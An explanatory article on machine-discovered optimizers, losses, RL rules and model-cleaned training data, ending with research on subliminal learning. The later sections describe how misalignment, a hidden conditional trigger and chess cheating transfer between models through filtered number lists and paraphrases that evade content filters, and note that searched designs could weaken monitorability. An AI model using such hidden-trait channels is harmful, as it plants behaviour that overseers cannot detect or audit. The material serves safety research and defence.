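Liu and colleagues ran a second search that rewarded only text prediction. Its best design predicted the last words of short passages much better than Context-First DeltaNet did, but was worse on encyclopaedia text, common-sense questions and hidden facts. This suggests that a search can improve its score while its designs get worse at something the score leaves out. In the same way, designs could become harder to monitor or less resistant to malicious instructions.

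An architecture contains no trained parameters, so it seems unlikely to pass on a trait such as flattery from the agent that designed it. But if a design makes models harder to monitor, every successor built with it will have the same weakness, even if developers replace all the training text.

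## Optimizers and loss functions found by search

After each batch of training text, software calculates a gradient for every weight, or parameter, in the network. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer uses these gradients to update the weights. The simplest optimizer multiplies each gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. Developers also choose the loss, and in post-training they often replace next-word prediction with a loss based on preferences or rewards.

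Computer searches have found optimizers and loss functions that can be written in a few lines. A programmer can check whether code calculates such a formula correctly, but researchers have to train models with the formula to find out whether it lowers the loss faster than alternatives. Even then, they don't know what kind of model it produces, because two models can reach the same loss and differ in other ways.

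### Lion's update rule

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used a search to find Lion, which needs only one. Write w for a weight, g for its gradient and m for the running average, called the momentum. Lion does the following at each step:

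1. u = sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g)
2. w ← w − η·(u + λ·w)
3. m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g

The sign function gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. η is the learning rate, and λ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero.

Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.001 and 1, the learning rate is 0.0001, and there is no weight decay and no momentum yet. The sums in line 1 are 0.0001 and 0.1. Both have the sign +1, so both weights fall by 0.0001. The simplest optimizer would have moved the second weight a thousand times as far as the first. The size of a gradient still affects later steps, because the momentum is now 0.00001 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. If the next gradient is −0.001 for both, the sums are −0.000091 and 0.0089, so the first weight rises while the second falls again.

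Such examples make good tests of the code. Suppose a programmer swaps 0.9 and 0.99. With a momentum of 0.01 and a gradient of −0.5, the correct sum is −0.041, but the faulty code computes 0.0049 and moves the weight the wrong way. Comparing the code's result with the correct sum exposes the mistake, but a training run might not, because a model would probably still learn with the swapped numbers.

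### How the search found Lion

Each candidate was a short program built from 45 mathematical functions. The search started with 1,000 copies of AdamW, then repeatedly drew two programs at random, copied the better one with a line added, deleted or altered, and dropped the oldest program. To score a program, it trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip. Starting from AdamW helped a great deal, since a random search through two million programs found nothing close to AdamW.

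The programs were intended for tasks more than 10,000 times as large as these trials. In many searches, programs kept scoring higher on the small tasks after their scores on larger ones had begun to fall. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore retested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large.

The program they selected was longer than Lion, and they simplified it by hand. Some of the changes can be justified by algebra alone. One line calculated a hyperbolic cosine that the program overwrote before using it. Another divided m by √(m²), which gives the sign of m unless m is zero. But they dropped two other operations, an arcsine and a limit on the size of the gradient, because models trained without them were just as good.

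They also merged two running variables into one. With factors of 0.9 and 1.1, the pair behaves like a single average with a factor of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. The search's constants were 0.899 and 1.109, which give 0.997, so Lion is close but not equivalent to the program the search found.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that another evolutionary search also produced sign-based updates. That search used training runs of only 500 steps, and the optimizer it found kept some terms that Lion had dropped.

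### Lion against well-tuned rivals

Lion's original results were strongest for images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one transformer classified 77.4% of images correctly after training with Lion and 75.5% after training with AdamW, averaged over three runs. On a larger collection, Lion matched AdamW's accuracy with as little as a fifth of the computation. It trained language models up to twice as fast on two small datasets. Lion also uses less memory because it stores one average instead of two, so one image model needed eight TPU chips instead of 16. Google adopted Lion for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

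Later comparisons on language models were less favourable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned 11 optimizers separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a comparison that gives both the same value is unfair to one of them. Many earlier papers had also used a badly tuned AdamW. Adjusting its learning rate alone made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast.

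Lion needed at most 5% more training text than a well-tuned AdamW to reach the same loss, and sometimes slightly less. Its disadvantage grew with model size.

Lion's performance also depends heavily on batch size. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models and found that Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but beat AdamW in short runs with batches eight times as large. Small batches give noisy gradients, and taking the sign can magnify the noise. If nine batches give a gradient of −1 and one gives +10, the average is +0.1, but nine of the ten signs are wrong. Lion uses momentum to average out some of this noise before taking the sign, and larger batches remove more of it.

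Much of the work in 2026 concerned Muon, an optimizer that treats each matrix of weights as a unit. Wen and colleagues had measured a speedup of 1.4 times for the fastest such optimizers on small models but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and they predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion. But Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found that Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters and trillions of tokens of text. The ranking also depends on whether researchers compare the optimizers on equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss in all 20 paired runs on equal data. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half the time.

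Lion appears in fewer of these newer tests. *OLion* (2026) reports that a new variant of Lion did better than Lion, Muon and AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model. The variant's inventors ran the comparison and used default settings for the older optimizers, so it is weak evidence about how good Lion can be.

### The hidden limit on every weight

Lion had been public for eight months when Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, showed that weight decay changes the problem it solves. Lion doesn't simply look for the lowest loss. It looks for the lowest loss at which every weight satisfies

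|w| ≤ 1/λ.

A rearrangement of line 2, which *LionMuon* (2026) also uses, shows where the limit comes from:

w − η·(u + λ·w) = (1 − ηλ)·w + ηλ·(−u/λ).

Because u is +1 or −1 (apart from the rare zero), the new weight is a weighted average of the old weight and either 1/λ or −1/λ. A weight already between −1/λ and 1/λ therefore stays there, and a weight outside those limits moves closer to them at every step. With λ = 10, the limits are ±0.1. If the learning rate is 0.001, a weight of 0.2 becomes at most 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.199, so the part above the limit shrinks by at least 1% per step.

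This argument doesn't establish that Lion finds a low loss within the limits. To address this, Chen, Liu and colleagues constructed a quantity that combines the loss with the momentum. They proved that this quantity never rises once all the weights are within the limits, at least for an idealised Lion with infinitely small steps.

In one example, the loss is (x − 1.5)² + y², which is lowest at x = 1.5 and y = 0. With weight decay λ = 0.5, the limit on the size of each coordinate is 2, so Lion can reach that point. With λ = 1.5, x can't exceed 0.67, so the loss can't fall below about 0.69. In an image classifier trained with λ = 10, all the weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps. Without weight decay, the weights kept growing.

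At the weight decay that suited Wen and colleagues' language models, the limit is about 1.7. Most weights in a language model are far smaller, so the limit may have little effect. A developer who tried a much higher weight decay could reach the limit without knowing it existed.

### DiscoPOP, a loss that can favour the rejected answer

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote new losses for training on preference data, here pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. The losses depend on

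ρ = ln(P_chosen / P⁰_chosen) − ln(P_rejected / P⁰_rejected),

where P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and P⁰ is the probability it gave at the start. So ρ begins at 0 and grows as the model shifts towards the chosen answer. If the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, ρ is 2·ln 2, or about 1.4.

The standard loss, called DPO, is ln(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β is a setting. It falls steadily as ρ grows. DiscoPOP mixes this with an exponential:

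loss = (1 − s)·ln(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s·e^(−βρ), with s = 1/(1 + e^(−βρ/τ)).

Both β and τ were 0.05 during the search, so s depended on ρ alone.

In the search, GPT-4 received earlier loss functions and their scores and wrote a new one as code. If the code passed basic tests, such as a check that its output had the right shape, the system used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 then graded the model's answers on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and the system added the score to the next prompt.

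After the search had tried about 100 candidates, DiscoPOP had scored 7.916 out of 10 and DPO 7.888. That 0.028 lead is smaller than the 0.078 gap between two models that both used DPO. The highest-scoring candidate, at 7.978, then did slightly worse than DPO on a new dialogue test. On that test, GPT-4 rated DiscoPOP's answers above its own 13.2% of the time and DPO's 11.2% of the time, each with a standard error of about one percentage point. Lu and colleagues singled out DiscoPOP partly because it did well on such new tests, so those results are less independent as evidence. On a summarisation test, DPO was slightly ahead.

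Lu and colleagues then examined the formula and were surprised by its shape near the starting point. Putting in numbers shows the problem:

| ρ | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| −1 | 0.718 | 0.808 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1 | 0.668 | 0.875 |
| 1.4 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 5 | 0.576 | 0.777 |

Training starts at ρ = 0, where DiscoPOP's loss slopes down towards the rejected answer (negative ρ). There is a valley at about ρ = −2.4, where the probability of the rejected answer relative to the chosen one is 11 times what it was at the start. To reach the chosen side, training has to cross a hill at about ρ = 1.4. This hill makes the loss non-convex, whereas a convex loss has no separate valleys in which training can get stuck.

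Models trained with DiscoPOP still did well, probably because the hill is narrow. In a 200-token answer, making each token 1% more likely adds 2 to ρ, so learning from other examples could easily move the model past the hill. Lu and colleagues suggest that the odd region might even help by adding some randomness to training.

It did cause trouble at other values of β. In a test that rewarded positive film reviews, a model trained with β = 0.01 wrote mostly negative ones, and Lu and colleagues suspect it was stuck in the valley. With β at 2.5 or above, training collapsed. They note that the search had used only β = 0.05.

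A simple test of whether the loss always falls as ρ grows would have revealed the valley before any training. But the test would also have rejected a loss that turned out to work well, at least at the setting the search selected it for.

The paper also contains a mistake that comparing the code with the formula would catch. It prints DiscoPOP's formula on two successive lines, with (s − 1) in the first and (1 − s) in the second. At ρ = 0, the first gives 0.153 and the second 0.847. The first line is wrong. If a programmer copied it, the loss would keep falling as ρ goes to minus infinity, which would train the model to prefer the rejected answers by an ever larger margin.

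### ASI-Evolve's reinforcement-learning rules

ASI-Evolve, the system that searched for architectures, also redesigned a reinforcement-learning rule called GRPO. With GRPO, a model writes several answers to a problem, and training reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Over 300 rounds, the agents tried new rules on a 4-billion-parameter model, and ten beat GRPO. Xu and colleagues then tested the best of these on a 14-billion-parameter model. The rule listed first scored as follows on five sets of mathematics problems.

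| Test | GRPO | New rule | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 3.6 |
| AMC | 67.5 | 80.0 | 12.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 31.7 | 11.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 29.6 | 9.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.9 | 51.0 | 5.0 |

The largest gains are on the smallest tests. All the AMC scores are multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with a set of 40 questions, so the gain of 12.5 points is five questions. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 9.7 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions. The gain on OlympiadBench is smaller but more reliable, because the scores are consistent with a set of 675 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. Xu and colleagues call the improvements of three rules statistically significant but report no margins of error. Since all five scores rose, the first rule is probably better than GRPO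 in this setting, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Xu and colleagues describe two of the rules in words. One compares each answer with every other answer in the group, instead of with the average. It takes the difference between the two rewards, squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 with tanh, and averages the results.

This change does little if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as is common for mathematics problems. Suppose one answer in four is right. Subtracting the average reward gives the right answer 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The new rule gives 0.76 and −0.25. For any number of right answers, the two methods differ only by a constant factor. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the gain would then have to come mainly from dropping that division or from the rule's other parts, one of which randomly ignores the most influential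 tokens.

The other rule limits how much a token's probability may change in one update, and the limit is tighter when the token's reward signal is larger. Xu and colleagues argue that this limit makes training more stable.

### DiscoRL's learned rule

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a system whose learning rule is a neural network with no short formula. The rule gives a game-playing agent targets for its choice of moves and its internal predictions, and the agent learns by adjusting towards them. One version averaged 13.86 over the middle half of its scores on Atari video games, more than any earlier hand-designed rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The rule also worked on games that were not used to train it.

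That last result is notable because Chen, Liang and colleagues chose to search for readable programs partly because, they argued, learned neural optimizers generalise poorly. They also wanted rules that people could analyse, which is harder with DiscoRL. Oh and colleagues released the trained numbers of one version, so engineers can check that a copy gives the same targets as the original. But nobody can rearrange those numbers in one line, as they can Lion's formula, to find a limit that holds for every input. Researchers have to run the rule on examples and study the results. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares methods of finding such rules by how easy the results are to interpret, as well as by performance and the resources the methods need.

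DiscoRL learned its rule from training games, so the rule could also pass a quirk of those games on to every agent that learns from it. An engineer could read Lion's three lines and see that they contain no such quirk.

### Different models at a similar loss

A formula as short as Lion's can still influence which of many possible models training produces. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the analysis of Lion to Muon. With weight decay, Muon limits how much each matrix can stretch a vector, also to 1/λ. Take λ = 1 and the matrix

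[1 1 ; 1 1].

All four entries are within Lion's limit, but the matrix turns the vector (1, 1) into (2, 2), doubling its length, which exceeds Muon's limit. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that an optimizer of this family can end up at a zero-loss solution, from some starting point, exactly when that solution is within the optimizer's limit. Lion and Muon can therefore both reach zero loss, but the sets of solutions they can end up at are different.

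In real training runs, Wen and colleagues found that the overall size of the weights varied widely between optimizers, even when the losses were close. These differences in size didn't necessarily affect what the models could do. At 1.2 billion parameters, models trained with AdamW, Muon and a variant of AdamW averaged 67.2, 67.0 and 66.7 across ten benchmarks.

Chen, Liang and colleagues trained language models of three sizes, the largest with 7.5 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens using either Lion or Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW. At each size, the two models predicted text equally well throughout training, but the one trained with Lion scored higher on average when it had to pick up a task from one example. For the largest models, the averages with Lion and Adafactor were 24.7 and 24.1 on tasks that involve writing text, and 61.7 and 61.3 on tasks that test understanding.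 These gaps are small enough that chance could account for some of them.

Larger differences have appeared after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared 1.2-billion-parameter models that had learned from the same amount of text. The model first trained with AdamW solved 27.8% of a set of school mathematics problems after fine-tuning with AdamW, and 26.4% after fine-tuning with Muon. The model first trained with Muon solved 30.8% and 33.8%, respectively. Each model did better when fine-tuned with the optimizer it was first trained with. Training on the same amount of text doesn't guarantee equal loss, so part of Muon's lead may come from better pretraining.

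*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned each optimizer for the lowest pretraining loss, then measured how much the models learned and forgot during fine-tuning. Which optimizer's models did better depended on the amount of pretraining text. A developer who picks an optimizer by its pretraining loss therefore still has to fine-tune the model to find out how well it learns and how much it forgets.

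## Training text selected or written by models

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from its training corpus, although the optimizer influences which of many possible models training produces. Language models now select documents for that corpus, rewrite them and write new ones. Software can check several properties of the resulting text, but not how good a model trained on it will be. A model trained on this text can also acquire a trait of the model that wrote it, even if the text doesn't mention the trait.

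### What software can check in a corpus

A program can easily find exact duplicates by reducing each document to a short code and looking for matching codes. For near-duplicates, the developer has to set a threshold, such as 80% identical wording. A program can recognise email addresses and phone numbers by their form. Names are harder, because it needs context to tell whether "Rose" is a person or a flower.

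Developers also search training text for test questions, because a model that has memorised the answers gets a higher score than it deserves. The usual method looks for shared sequences of words. For example, "Which organ in the human body produces the hormone insulin?" has ten words, so it contains three eight-word sequences. A search for those sequences finds any web page that quotes the question, but it misses a page that words it as "Where does the body make insulin?"

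*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes such a search by the developers of a family of open models. They looked for shared sequences of eight tokens, gave rare sequences more weight and removed documents that scored above a set threshold. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches. Overlapping documents usually make up a tiny part of a corpus. *FLUX* (2026) reports 243 among 62 million documents, and 117 of the 243 overlapped with MMLU.

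K2-Horizon's developers acknowledge that the search misses paraphrases and translations. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) tested several published filtering methods on training examples that meant the same as a test question, and the methods removed few of the examples. Exact copies also get through. The paper found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning data for an Olmo model.

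*Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that some test questions were on the web because benchmarks had taken them from web pages, and others because blogs and papers had quoted them as examples. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a web search for 513 MMLU questions, which found closely matching wording together with the correct answer for 13.8% of them.

A document's origin is also a matter of fact, but the text doesn't always show it. If nobody recorded which person or model wrote a page, software can only estimate its origin.

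### Cleaning instructions chosen by a judge model

ASI-Evolve, the system that searched for architectures and reinforcement-learning rules, also searched for ways to clean training text. Xu and colleagues summarise this work, and *Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail under the name DataEvolve. The two papers give the same scores, so they count as one experiment.

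The raw material was 672 billion tokens of academic web pages on mathematics, computer science, medicine and other sciences. Mi and colleagues divided it into eight categories by subject and quality, and ran 30 rounds of the search on each:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads 100 documents and lists their defects, such as leftover menus and broken equations.
2. A second model, o4-mini, writes cleaning instructions, usually by revising the best earlier ones.
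3. A third, gpt-oss-120b, rewrites 500 documents according to the instructions.
4. GPT-5-mini, the judge model, compares 50 of the rewritten documents with the originals, scores each pair from 1 to 10 and comments on what is still wrong.

The search uses the average of the 50 scores to choose which instructions the next round starts from. It never trains a model on the cleaned text, because that would take thousands of GPU hours for each set of instructions. The average is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.2 points if single scores have a standard deviation of 1.5.

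The judge's scoring guide covers whether the cleaning was complete, whether the text improved and whether the meaning survived, but not whether the text is true. In one example from the paper, a forum page has two answers about where the function n²x(1 − x²)ⁿ reaches its maximum between 0 and 1. The first correctly gives x = 1/√(2n + 1). The second gets the derivative wrong and gives 1/√(n + 1). For n = 1 the function is x − x³, whose derivative 1 − 3x² is zero at 1/√3, while the second answer gives 1/√2. The cleaned page has tidier notation and still contains both answers, in line with the rewriting model's instructions to leave the mathematical logic alone.

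For each category, Mi and colleagues applied the highest-scoring instructions to all the documents, which left 504 billion tokens. They then trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of either raw text, text cleaned with lower-scoring instructions, or text cleaned with the highest-scoring ones.

| Test | Raw text | Lower-scoring instructions | Best instructions |
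|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 27.49 | 32.55 | 46.13 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.31 | 20.61 | 39.12 |
| MedQA | 26.77 | 26.11 | 40.25 |
| MedMCQA | 28.86 | 30.28 | 40.97 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.52 | 48.41 | 49.32 |
| TriviaQA | 25.33 | 26.96 | 26.65 |
| HellaSwag | 65.32 | 64.36 | 62.21 |
| Average of all 18 tests | 40.17 | 41.20 | 44.13 |

### What could explain the gain on MMLU

The best instructions raised the average by 3.96 points and MMLU by 18.64. MMLU has thousands of questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a gain of that size. But the first four tests in the table contribute 3.5 of the 3.96 points, and the other 14 rose by only 0.6 points on average.

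Mi and colleagues argue that raw web pages contain many facts buried in clutter, and that removing the clutter helps a model learn more of them. The 5.8-point gain on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, supports this. But the score on TriviaQA, where the model has to state facts in its own words, rose by only 1.3 points.

Another possibility is that the model learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. On the first four tests, the model trained on raw text scored close to chance, which is 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on the others. The evaluation software that Mi and colleagues used normally scores these four tests by the letter the model chooses, but scores ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by the text of the answers. Small models often do poorly when they must answer with a letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model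 beat chance on MMLU only when researchers scored it on the text of the answers. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) likewise attributes small models' trouble with such questions mainly to the format rather than to missing knowledge.

The middle column of the table fits this explanation. From the lower-scoring instructions to the best, ARC-Challenge rose by 0.9 points and TriviaQA fell by 0.3, so the model's knowledge seems to have changed little. But MMLU rose by 13.6 points and CommonsenseQA by 18.5. Scoring the same models on the text of the answers would show how much of the gain comes from knowledge.

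Chance may also have played a part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers reset the last layer of a small model with 80 different seeds and retrained it on the same mixture of news text and MMLU questions. Some of the models never learned to give a valid answer and scored near 0%, while others reached 25% or more. If a model either learns the answer format or doesn't, one run per corpus can produce a large gap by chance, and Mi and colleagues report no repeated runs. *Meta-rater* (2025) notes that models below 7 billion parameters usually score near chance on MMLU however their data was chosen.

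Nobody has ruled out overlap between the training text and the benchmarks. Mi and colleagues write that they didn't remove benchmark questions, and argue that cleaning a corpus is unlikely to change how many of them it contains. That is plausible, but cleaning could make the questions easier to learn. Also, the model trained on raw text was trained on only about three quarters of its corpus, while the model trained on cleaned text went through nearly all of its own.

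A rough calculation suggests that overlap alone isn't enough. A model that memorised the 13.8% of MMLU questions found by the web search and guessed the rest would score about 35% (13.8 + 0.25 × 86.2), well short of 46%. However, the search could have missed many questions, especially paraphrased ones. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used a better test on other corpora, removing overlapping documents before training and, separately, rescoring the models without the overlapping questions. The gain being studied remained in both cases, so overlap couldn't have caused it.

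The score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, fell by 3.1 points. The gap appeared at the start of training and stayed. Mi and colleagues suspect that the score fell because cleaning removed informal language. Their instructions for one mathematics category listed slang, greetings and filler words among the things to delete. A judge that gives tidy academic prose high scores will favour such instructions, even if the developer also wants the model to handle everyday language.

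### Subliminal learning

Mi and colleagues tested whether cleaning preserved meaning by comparing 1,500 documents before and after, and measured a high average similarity. But text can carry more than its meaning. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

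The main experiment has five steps:

1. Give a language model an instruction to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways.

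The students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The control was needed because training on thousands of number lists might by itself change which animal a model names. Both students were trained only on numbers in the same format, so the difference must come from which numbers their teachers generated.

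More serious traits can pass the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure computer code. Misaligned here means that it tended to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They filtered its number lists as before and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. So did a student trained on the teacher's written reasoning about mathematics problems, even though the researchers had kept only reasoning that was harmless and led to the right answer. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

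Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had let some hint of the trait through. They asked language models to find signs of it in the data, placed examples in a model's prompt to see whether they had any effect there, and read many examples themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait.

A better sign that the numbers have no hidden meaning is that they don't affect other models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a student based on the same model, but not those of a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

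### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point is needed. Madl (2026) writes out the algebra for a simple case in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*.

Teacher and student start with the same weights, w. The teacher then learns something that changes its weights by d, to w + d. The student imitates the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which may be unrelated to what the teacher learned. For an input x, let J(x) be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight, measured at w. If d is small,

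teacher's output − student's output ≈ J(x)d.

The student's loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, averaged over the inputs. One step of the simplest optimizer, with learning rate η, therefore changes the student's weights by approximately

s = η · average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. To see whether s points the same way as d, multiply their matching entries and add the results. This inner product is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite ones:

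d · s = η · average of dᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d = η · average of |J(x)d|².

Each |J(x)d|² is a sum of squares, so the average can't be negative. It is zero only if, to this level of approximation, the teacher's change had no effect on its outputs for any of the inputs. Otherwise the student's first step has a component towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student imitates next-token probabilities instead, each term becomes a variance, which can't be negative either.

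Take a model with two weights, a and b, whose output for the input (x₁, x₂) is a·x₁ + b·x₂. Both copies start with weights (0, 0), and the teacher's training moves it to (3, 1). The student imitates the teacher on the single input (1, −1), for which the teacher's output is 3 − 1 = 2 and its own is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, its step is

0.1 × 2 × (1, −1) = (0.2, −0.2).

The inner product with (3, 1) is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which equals 0.1 × 2².

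The student never saw the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in training, and both models' outputs for them started at 0. For (1, 0), the teacher's output rose to 3 and the student's rose to 0.2. For (0, 1), the teacher's output rose to 1, but the student's fell to −0.2. The theorem guarantees that the student moves towards the teacher overall, but a particular trait may still fail to transfer or may move the other way.

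The guarantee depends on where the student starts. If it starts at (5, 0), its output for (1, −1) is 5, which must decrease to match the teacher's 2. The student's step is 0.1 × (−3) × (1, −1) = (−0.3, 0.3), and the inner product of that step with (3, 1) is −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6.

Madl demonstrates the effect with a network that recognises handwritten digits, following a similar experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no meaning. A teacher network learns to recognise digits. A student network learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, with no digits in its training data. The student still recognises digits well above chance if it started from the same weights as the teacher, but otherwise does no better than chance.

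The theorem covers one small step, while real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed. In the owl experiment the teacher differed from the student only in its instruction, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, examined teachers of this kind. They measured how much more likely each number list was with the instruction than without it, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that two numbers are equally likely to come next without the instruction, and that the instruction changes the odds to 60% and 40%. The average difference over the teacher's choices is

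0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02.

The value for a single choice can be positive or negative, but this average is positive whenever the instruction changes the odds at all. In the experiments, a list's score correlated only weakly with its immediate effect on the student, between 0.05 and 0.27. When the lists were sorted into groups by score and a student was trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between the score and the student's total shift was about 0.8, so the signal can add up even if no single list looks unusual.

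### Paraphrases, skills and conditional behaviour

Nature Asia notes that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that it is still unclear how the signal passes between models. Research in 2026 extended the finding to ordinary prose and more complex behaviour.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had teacher models paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, then used a judge model to reject paraphrases that changed the meaning. Student models trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins and the teacher faithfully reworded the insults. With unrelated sentences, the effect was 11 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for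 owls.

This matters for corpora like Mi and colleagues', in which a model rewrites every document and keeps the meaning. The risk seems low in their case because their 3-billion-parameter models started from scratch and so didn't share a starting point with gpt-oss-120b. A developer who had a model rewrite text for its own further training would be much closer to Gisler and colleagues' experiment.

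In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on 11,000 answers from a teacher model that had learned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. The answers were to unrelated requests, and a filter had removed anything about counting letters or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In an earlier version of the experiment, which had a weaker effect, a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. Dubiński and colleagues also tried giving the original model written instructions, but none raised its accuracy above 29.8%, so the student had acquired more than a change of attitude.

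They also trained teachers to answer in French if a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students trained only on number lists from these teachers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none of the others. They also did this, slightly less often, for female names that hadn't appeared in the teachers' training. A developer whose tests included no female names would see nothing unusual.

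In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Its students, trained on number lists, cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers that Dubiński and colleagues had altered randomly did so in at most 7.3% of games.

Some of these conditions favoured transfer. The French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which contain more information than the numbers it chose. For the French experiment, Dubiński and colleagues also kept only the half of the lists most typical of the teacher. A student that learned from the chosen numbers alone needed 50 times as many lists to reach a rate of 17%, and the rate fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The letter-counting student learned from ordinary written answers instead, but it gained most when training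 changed only the attention layers in both models, which is not standard practice.

The transfer stopped when the teacher and student had different base models. A Nemotron student trained on answers from the letter-counting teacher, a Qwen model, scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%. The same Nemotron model reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting, so it could learn the skill.

### Searching the data for a hidden trait

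Content filters check for words or meanings connected with a trait, so they detect little in a list of numbers or a faithful paraphrase. They are still useful against text that expresses a trait openly, which is probably more common.

Data attribution ignores the meaning of training examples and estimates how much each one contributed to a particular behaviour. One way is to compare gradients. If a training example and the answer "dog" would push the model's weights in the same direction, the example probably makes that answer more likely. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on three models in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* In the best case, a preference for dogs in a Qwen model, the highest-ranked tenth of the tokens had the same effect as the whole dataset. For elephants in the same model, the ranking separated harmful from harmless tokens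 less well. When the methods ranked whole number lists instead of single tokens, they hardly worked on an Olmo model.

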